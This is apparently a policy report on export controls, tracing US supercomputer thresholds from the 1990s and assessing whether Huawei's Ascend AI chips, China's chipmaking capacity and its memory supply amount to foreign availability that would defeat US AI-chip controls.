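The Clinton administration used the 1995 study to redesign the controls. From January 1996, it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing. The table gives the thresholds that mattered most for China. Its dates from 1999 to 2002 are those of the president's announcements.

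| Date | Threshold | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputer definition agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 civilian buyers; 2,000 for buyers of military or weapons concern |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Tier 3 civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 civilian buyers; 12,500 for military buyers |
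| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All tier 3 buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All tier 3 buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All tier 3 buyers |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Tier 3, under a new measure |

Mass-market processors drove the later increases in the control threshold. In August 2000, the fastest one on sale rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers were about to release one rated at 6,100. They expected to sell four-processor computers of about 24,000 MTOPS that autumn and eight-processor computers of 26,000 early in 2001. The administration set the new threshold just above these, at 28,000. Without such increases, the controls would soon have covered office equipment. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. That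 was at least 30 times the supercomputer limit of 1991.

Distribution had also changed. Buyers could get new and used high-performance computers on a worldwide market, by mail order and from third-party sellers, according to a Commerce Department press release that Young (1998) reposted in *HPC Report*.

In 1991, computer experts advising the National Academies called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexed ones. Presidents continued to set fixed thresholds, however, and changed them five times in the two and a half years from July 1999.

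Congress had tried to slow the relaxation of controls. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and gave officials ten days to object. American officials also had to visit afterwards to check that the computer was where it should be. The visits could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used, which laboratory experts said was easy to hide.

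The 2006 measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit floating-point operations. It gave ordinary processors a weight of 0.3 and the vector processors of traditional supercomputers a weight of 0.9. An ordinary machine could perform 2.5 trillion operations a second, three times as many as a vector machine, before reaching the threshold of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. This focused the controls on the specialised computers that remained hardest to replace.

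### Was there evidence for relaxing the controls?

GAO reviewed the 1996 relaxation two years later and found it weakly justified. The Stanford study, the main analytical support for the change, did not estimate the cost of tracking computers or keeping them from reaching hostile countries. Officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, all computers below 4,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Nobody in the executive branch had assessed what China or Russia might do with the newly decontrolled computers.

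GAO also did its own review of foreign supply. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey US rules. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not supply usable figures. One German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries, and a British company had never sold outside the European Union. The Japanese, German and British governments all had their own controls. American officials believed that China's computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's and Russia's about 2,000, though China had announced one of 13,000. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

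Commerce replied that GAO was using an outdated Cold War concept and that foreign availability was too narrow a test in a global market. It said the controls were relaxed because technology was changing rapidly, computers were widely available and hard to control, and only a limited number of military tasks needed fast ones. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress that same year to set controls "above foreign availability". When GAO asked for the research behind the claim about military tasks, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. Defense said the study was one of many sources.

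The two departments' position is compatible with GAO's finding on foreign supply. A Chinese laboratory that could not buy a Japanese computer might still get an American one from a dealer in a third country, which would defeat the control without counting as foreign availability. Russia's nuclear weapons programme did illegally receive 17 computers, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. But a few known diversions do not establish that tracking was hopeless, and the agencies could not give GAO any evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines beyond the limits.

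The security effect was also larger for some countries than Commerce implied in its reply. In June 1998, the Energy Department concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. A new nuclear state would gain little, because a personal computer was enough to design a simple weapon.

By December 2000, GAO was calling the controls themselves ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers to exceed the threshold. It said the president had ignored this in his reports to Congress. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, although the 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The August report did not explain how any of them would affect American security.

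Commerce and Defense largely accepted the technical criticism. They rejected GAO's proposal for an expert panel, saying officials were already studying the matter, but produced no documents to show it. Commerce said the best countermeasure was to make sure American forces kept access to the best computers.

### Passing the threshold with ordinary machines

A cluster is a group of separate computers that share work over a network. Suppose a laboratory in a tier 3 country wanted 70,000 MTOPS in August 2000, when the threshold was 28,000. It could buy 40 personal computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, an eighth of the threshold, so an ordinary civilian buyer needed no licence. Their ratings add up to 140,000, so if the cluster lost half of that because the machines had to wait for one another, it would still deliver the equivalent of 70,000, two and a half times the threshold.

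The 50 percent loss is an assumption, and real losses varied with the task, but the total is realistic. An advisory committee told the Commerce Department in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. When the committee reported, the threshold for civilian buyers in China was 7,000 MTOPS.

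Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students how to program such systems. Running a cluster was harder than building one, since staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand unless a vendor supplied software to do it. Countries such as India and China, with plenty of skilled and inexpensive labour, could manage this more easily than an American laboratory.

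A cluster was a good substitute for an integrated supercomputer only if its computers could work mostly on their own. Image analysis divides easily into separate pieces, but in weather forecasting each part of the map affects its neighbours, so the computers must keep exchanging results. In 1995, the networks between clustered workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated supercomputer, in both capacity and delay. Goodman and colleagues therefore left clusters out of their lower bound, though they judged that about two-thirds of the research and design applications they had examined could run on clusters or networks at some adequate level.

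GAO listed a dozen possible remedies, including counting processors, monitoring exported computers remotely and controlling networking equipment. Experts thought networking equipment would be extremely difficult to restrict because companies around the world already made it. Another option was to raise the threshold to the performance clusters could then achieve, 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. The limit announced in January 2001 was higher, at 85,000 MTOPS.

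### Where AI chips differ

AI chips share several features that made 1990s computers hard to control. They are small, and buyers can keep adding more. Companies also sell them in large numbers, often through resellers. By these criteria, a single AI chip is probably harder to track than the multiprocessor computers that the Stanford team had already judged uncontrollable.

However, a hostile country gains much less from a single leak of AI chips than it could from a single computer in the 1990s. One uncontrolled computer could be enough to design an aircraft in 1995, whereas developers train frontier AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Smuggling in 100 chips would hardly help a country train such a model. The lower bound for AI chips therefore depends on how many a country can get as well as how fast each one is.

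The components of powerful computers are also less widely available than they were in the 1990s. Back then, only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to repay the billions of dollars it cost to develop a processor, so supercomputer makers used the same processors. Data centres now buy enough AI chips to pay for specialised designs. Few companies can design competitive AI chips, few factories can make them, and the chips need high-bandwidth memory that only a handful of suppliers produce. Office computers contain neither these chips nor this memory, so ordinary computer sales do not spread them around the world as they spread fast processors in the 1990s.

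Clustering is a less effective way around the controls for AI training than it was for many tasks in the 1990s. Chips training a large model together must exchange results continually, as computers forecasting the weather do, and slow links leave them idle. Faster links reduce this idle time, which is why Huawei's systems of many connected chips are a serious test of the controls. The work of running a finished model is often easier to divide, since different groups of chips can answer different users.

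The upper bound may also behave differently for AI. The computing power needed to design a particular aircraft did not grow, so mass-market machines eventually caught up with it. An AI developer trying to match the leading models needs more computing power as its rivals use more. If Washington wants to preserve a lead in AI, the upper bound rises with the frontier, and a gap can remain even as Chinese chips improve. If it wants to deny China's armed forces one capability, such as a model that can analyse satellite images, the upper bound stays fixed, and better programs and domestic chips will close the gap much as they did in the 1990s.

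## Do Chinese AI chips pass the foreign availability test?

Chinese AI chips can replace the older chips that Nvidia designed for export to China, at least for the Chinese military if its needs are modest. They cannot replace Nvidia's best chips for training frontier AI models. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Part 768 does not formally cover AI chips, but its four criteria are useful for identifying where the Chinese chips fall short.

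### Can Chinese buyers get them?

Availability-in-fact is the easiest criterion to meet, because an item qualifies if the country makes it. By June 2026, Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were on course to dominate China's market for AI servers, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

But buyers may have to wait or pay more. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for its chips. An AI chip is useless without memory, so Huawei is selling those customers only part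 of a substitute.

### One chip against another

To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics in the US control list and resemble the US item in other key respects. The table compares three Ascend chips with Nvidia's H20, H200 and B300. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the limits in force at the time, and the B300 was its leading chip at the start of 2026. Total processing performance (TPP) is speed multiplied by bit length.

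| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Link to other chips, each way (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,500 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | about 8,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | about 8,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

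Most of the Ascend and B300 figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, or are derived from its data. All three Ascends have a TPP above 4,800, the threshold at which BIS puts a chip in its most tightly controlled class, so they have the characteristic that the control list specifies. Whether they are comparable to American chips in other respects depends on which American chip they are compared with.

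The 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and more than three times its TPP, but only half the H200's TPP. The 910C comes closer to the H200 on paper, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 percent as well as the H100, which has the same logic die as the H200. The 910C's TPP is almost 80 percent of the H100's, so its actual performance was about a quarter lower than its TPP would suggest.

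The B300 has almost seven times the TPP of either Ascend 950. That ratio is for 4-bit arithmetic, at which the B300 is unusually fast, so the gap would be smaller for a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits. But the B300 also has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, which is a large advantage when a trained model generates answers, because the chip must repeatedly read the model from memory.

Huawei's chips are not cheap enough to make up for this. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which made the two equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, the 950DT offers, per dollar, only about half as much bandwidth as the B300 and less than a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic.

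Ascends also use more energy for the same work. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with the same SMIC process found denser circuits than before but a significant efficiency gap.

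### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, using copper wires within a rack and optical links between racks. Any chip can send data to any other at the full 0.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's standard Blackwell system connects 72 chips in one rack at 0.9 terabytes a second each, but data leaving the rack moves at about a ninth of that speed.

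In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 draws roughly 560 kilowatts, about four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. It does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation takes more than twice the energy. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips built this way would need about 15 megawatts, whereas Blackwell racks doing the same arithmetic would need a little over six. China generates plenty of electricity, so the extra power is unlikely to rule these systems out, but it makes them more expensive to run. The optical links and switches also add parts that can fail.

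Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. Its computing power in 4-bit arithmetic equals that of about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At this size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data crossing between pods shares links that may be congested. According to Huawei, each chip can send data into the network at 1 terabyte a second, but the data may reach a chip in another pod more slowly.

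How much this matters depends on the work. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. When those parts are spread over many chips, each chip stores and runs less of the model, and the messages between chips are tiny, which suits the SuperPoD. Other work needs heavy traffic between distant chips and would leave many of them waiting. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the system handles such traffic. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but it found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for the weakness of the chips.

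### What developers have done with Ascends

Part 768 accepts users' records as evidence of quality, and many such records now exist for Chinese chips. They are strongest for inference, the running of a finished model. DeepSeek's V4-pro, released in April 2026, runs on Chinese chips, but DeepSeek did not use them for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data.

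Even inference takes extra effort on Huawei's Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes moving two services from Nvidia's hardware to Ascends, one that judged other models' answers and one that tested models on medical images. On paper, a 16-card Ascend system had ample memory and fast enough links for the job, but the engineers met many failures and hard limits, which they traced to the chip, its compiler and Huawei's software rather than to their own models. Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Ascend 950 supports the programming style that Nvidia's CUDA software uses, which should make it easier to move programs over.

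Training on Ascends has gone from failure to some success. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on them. Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Later attempts went better:

- December 2025: China Telecom and Huawei described models of 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, trained from start to finish on Ascends (*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025)). Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to several thousand.
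- June 2026: A team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to refine DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model after pre-training, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers trained DeepSeek's V4 models further on Ascends, including on problems from operations research.
- June 2026: The delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had pre-trained on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. Meituan did not name the supplier but said it had used Huawei's communication software, according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*.
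- November 2026: China Telecom released a 285-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*.

LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can train a strong model. It beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks (Udinmwen 2026, *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*). Only weeks before its release, Feng had written that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training (Feng 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Still, we can't tell from a finished model how much chip time its developer lost to crashes and idle processors. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which suggests that they don't consider Huawei's Ascend chips as good.

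Some of these successes are also weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability than they seem. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Models trained on 910Cs therefore show that Huawei can design a capable chip, but not that Chinese factories can make one without foreign parts.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip needs logic dies to do the arithmetic, memory to supply their data, and a package that connects the two. A shortage of any of these limits production.

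SMIC makes the logic dies. It cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it exposes each wafer several times with older machines. This takes longer, and every exposure is another chance for a defect. A chip usually fails if a defect lands on it, so large dies suffer most. A simple model is:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

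In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only about 18 percent of dies would work at the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres), compared with 35 percent at the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. Huawei's 2026 chip has a lower TPP than its 2025 chip, probably because Huawei gave up speed to get more chips.

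Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can make vary widely. In February 2026, sources put output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years (TrendForce, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years*, 2026). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had expected SMIC alone to reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026 (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly started making 7-nanometre chips too, but only on a small scale (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

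Even the lowest estimate would be enough for Huawei's newest chips. If 35 percent of the dies work and a fifth of the finished packages fail, each wafer yields about 20 Ascend 950s. Making a million a year would take roughly 4,000 wafers a month.

But Huawei's AI chips have to share SMIC's capacity with its phone chips and with other companies' chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate limit than chip design. Part 768 treats spare factory capacity as evidence of sufficient quantity, and SMIC has little. It was using 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion in the following quarter because demand for AI-related chips grew faster than SMIC had expected (Ma,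 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

*华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column on TMTPost, estimates that SMIC can make 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese customers want 4.2 million. It puts Huawei's share of the relevant capacity at 43 percent and Cambricon's at 9 to 11 percent. These figures need caution because the column also gives Huawei 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, or only 21 percent. But the shortage it describes is plausible, especially for small designers. Four of them, Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, together shipped about 258,000 AI cards in 2025, less than a third of Huawei's total.

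Packaging is less of a constraint. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience, and China can still import many of the tools. Packaging will become harder as Huawei puts more and larger dies in each package, because one bad connection can ruin more good silicon.

### Memory is the tightest limit

Huawei built most of its recent chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. More than half of these came from Samsung in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement. A Huawei 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stacks in 2026.

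Chinese memory makers are not ready to replace foreign suppliers of HBM. CXMT, the largest, had planned to make HBM3, the generation used in the H100, but reportedly postponed it to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). Huawei has designed its own HBM and will present it at a conference in February 2027 (すまほん!!, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026), but the design still needs a factory that can produce it.

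The HBM shortage shaped the Ascend 950. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei made the 950PR for the prompt stage and seems to have given it ordinary, slower memory, which China can make in quantity. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can handle both stages.

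This change also explains why a well-informed forecast was too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, because CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI similarly estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei raised its total by making hundreds of thousands of chips without HBM, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models.

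### Less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output

To estimate Huawei's production, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support. It then converted them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. For the 910C, which does not support 8-bit arithmetic, it used 16-bit speed instead. The last column of the table shows the H100-equivalents for each group of chips.

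| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, equal to 880,000 H100s, is 3.8 percent of that, and the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is only 6 percent. The smuggling figures are the least certain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high if CXMT was still not producing in volume in late November.

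Other estimates for Huawei or China range from 1 million to more than 5 million chips, but none comes near Nvidia's computing power. The last two shares in this table use Epoch AI's conversion and its total for Nvidia.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case for Huawei | 1 million | under 3% |
| Epoch AI, Huawei | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, high case for Huawei | 2 million | about 4% |
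| TMTPost, all AI chips from SMIC | 2.6 million | about 7% |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei with unlimited HBM | over 5 million | about 17% |

The highest figure is what Huawei could have made without the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it also shows how much the shortage matters.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia even as Chinese memory production grows. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so it can produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM. By 2028, the memory advantage would fall to 11 times, but the arithmetic advantage would grow to nine times, for a total gap of about 100 times. Smuggling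 could raise Huawei's output, but even if smuggled HBM were ten times the domestic supply, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

In an optimistic case where Chinese memory makers expand enormously, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei plans to catch up later by stacking layers of logic on top of each other. It intends to release the first Ascend made this way in 2030 and to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028. These dates are uncertain, and Epoch AI does not estimate production for 2031, so its forecast is less useful for judging the next decade than the rest of this one.

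### Does a chip made with American tools count as foreign?

The non-US source criterion requires a supplier outside US jurisdiction, and many Ascend chips fail a strict reading of it. SMIC's factories contain American machines, which can be enough to bring a chip under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule. TSMC also made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of US controls, according to Patel and colleagues. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that Huawei's 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in violation of its rules, and that using them could itself be a violation.

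That reading is a poor test of whether a control works. A Chinese company that buys Ascends from Huawei gets computing power whether or not BIS claims authority over the chips. If BIS counted every such chip as American, it could find that China had no foreign substitute even when Chinese data centres were full of Ascends.

A more useful test is whether the United States and its allies could still cut off the supply. The 910Cs and some of the 950DTs depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally. These chips make up 43 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. Without them, Huawei's output would fall to about 2 percent of Nvidia's. Chips with Chinese memory are harder to stop because SMIC already owns the machines that make them, though it still needs spare parts and would need more machines to expand.

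The same question applies to other Chinese designers. TMTPost reports that Kunlunxin, the chip business of the internet company Baidu, has relied mainly on Samsung's factories and is moving its production to SMIC. The move will make its chips less exposed to foreign governments, but it will also add another customer waiting for SMIC's production capacity.

### Two products and two purposes

Whether Chinese chips are an adequate substitute depends on which American chip they would replace and what the control is meant to prevent. "Yes" in the last column means foreign supply has made the control largely futile.

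| American chip | Purpose of the control | Comparable quality? | Sufficient quantity? | Foreign availability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Deny military users computing power | Yes | Yes, if they need tens of thousands of chips | Yes |
| H20 | Limit frontier AI training | Yes, though only the scarce 950DT matches its memory bandwidth | No | No |
| B300 | Deny military users computing power | No, but several Ascends can often do the same job | Yes, for the same modest needs | In part |
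| B300 | Limit frontier AI training | No | No | No |

Suppose China's armed forces need as much computing power as 5,000 H100s to analyse satellite images and run simulations. On paper, about 10,000 Ascend 950DTs would provide it, which is 3 percent of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The government could supply the armed forces first, and Part 768 would not count the unmet demand of private companies.

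To match Colossus, an American data centre that McGuire estimates is equivalent to 275,000 H200s, a Chinese laboratory would need about 545,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is far more than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China's armed forces would face the same shortage if they wanted to train their own frontier models, and the test would then give the same result for both purposes.

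A sceptic could answer that Huawei's total output in 2026, counting every chip model, equals about three such data centres. If the Chinese government gave one laboratory most of the chips, that laboratory could train a very large model, but other companies would have few left to run their own models on. The computing power used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year, so the amount needed to match them keeps rising.

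For the H20, the answer depends on the type of work. A million H20s would add only about a sixth to the arithmetic capacity of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, but would slightly more than double their total memory bandwidth. Withholding the H20 therefore does little to limit pre-training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, but it could greatly limit how many users Chinese companies can serve. It also affects the later stages of training in which a model learns from its own answers, because the model must first generate those answers.

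BIS accepts a country's failure to seek an item in the West, and civilian use of the item, as indirect evidence of foreign availability. Both would be misleading here. Beijing has blocked purchases of the H20, but McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and China was asking Washington to relax its controls on HBM at the time. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained a model on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. That is reasonable evidence that the armed forces are not desperate for chips, but it doesn't show whether China has enough for everyone.

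### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

The best Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading American models by only months. This seems hard to reconcile with such a large gap in chip production, and it may mean that Chinese developers already have all the computing power they need.

The small lag is good evidence that the controls have not given American companies a long lead in the quality of released models. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese chips are an adequate substitute, because Chinese developers have other ways to keep up. Some rent American chips in data centres abroad. Some have Nvidia chips bought before the controls tightened or smuggled in. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computing power than teaching it the same skills from scratch.

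Models trained only on Chinese chips are better evidence, because their main training run did not use rented or stockpiled Nvidia hardware. LongCat-2.0's results suggest that such a model can be competitive, but there are still few. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips and reports that laboratories are experimenting with moving the earlier stages of training onto these chips.

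Efficient methods are another reason for the small lag, and they were central to an early argument that the chip controls were futile. In *Whack-a-Chip* (November 2024), Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie argued that Chinese companies were getting round the controls by using restricted chips and by getting more out of permitted ones. Each time the United States banned a chip, they argued, developers would learn to manage with the next one available. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent could run on H20s.

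Since then, Chinese developers have become more efficient. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, said its engineers had made its new M4 model 55 times as efficient in two months, partly by having it use only about 0.2 percent of the data in some calculations. Yet Yan gave M4 50 points out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). DeepSeek has also repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint.

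Efficiency gains do less to undermine a control meant to preserve a lead than one meant to deny a fixed capability, because American developers can adopt the same methods and apply them to far more chips. Chinese laboratories publish many of these methods.

The United States has also changed which products it restricts. Weeks after *Whack-a-Chip* appeared, BIS put controls on HBM, and these controls have limited Huawei's production more than a ban on any particular Nvidia chip could. Meanwhile, Washington has relaxed its policy on the H200, which is better for training than anything Huawei makes.

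## Can China get chipmaking tools and memory from other countries?

China cannot lawfully buy the most advanced lithography machines from anyone, and foreign makers need an American licence to sell it high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It can still buy many older machines, along with parts and servicing for them. The Netherlands and Japan enforce their own controls on the better tools, but the restriction on South Korean memory depends on American law. Chinese companies have replaced many foreign machines for etching and coating wafers but almost none for lithography.

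### Who supplies the tools and the memory

Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a wafer. The best ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength. The most precise DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Almost all of them come from ASML and Japan's Nikon.

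| Input | Main suppliers outside China | Controls | What China can still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Dutch licence | Nothing |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Dutch and Japanese licences, strictest for the best models | Older models for less advanced factories, parts and servicing |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US and Japanese licences for listed tools; US licences for almost anything going to an advanced Chinese factory | Tools for older chips; unlisted Japanese tools |
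| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | US licence, which also covers memory made abroad | HBM already packaged with a permitted chip |

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). But older DUV machines matter too, because SMIC uses them to make Huawei's AI chips.

A lithography machine can keep producing chips for many years if someone calibrates and repairs it. A ban on servicing would therefore gradually reduce what Chinese factories already make, whereas a ban on new machines limits how fast they can expand. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners 2026) points out that ASML has contracts to service machines in China.

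The HBM control keeps China from freely buying the memory separately, but every Nvidia H200 that Washington allows China to import contains foreign HBM that Chinese factories cannot yet match.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to adopt controls

The United States first sought to restrict sales of EUV machines. In 2019, after American officials objected, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship one to a Chinese customer. The Wassenaar Arrangement already listed EUV equipment, so the Netherlands did not need a new rule to do this.

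The American tool controls of October 2022 went well beyond the Wassenaar list. Lam Research now needed an American licence to ship etching tools to advanced Chinese factories, but its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron did not. American officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to add similar controls, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. Without naming China as the target, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of tool in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September.

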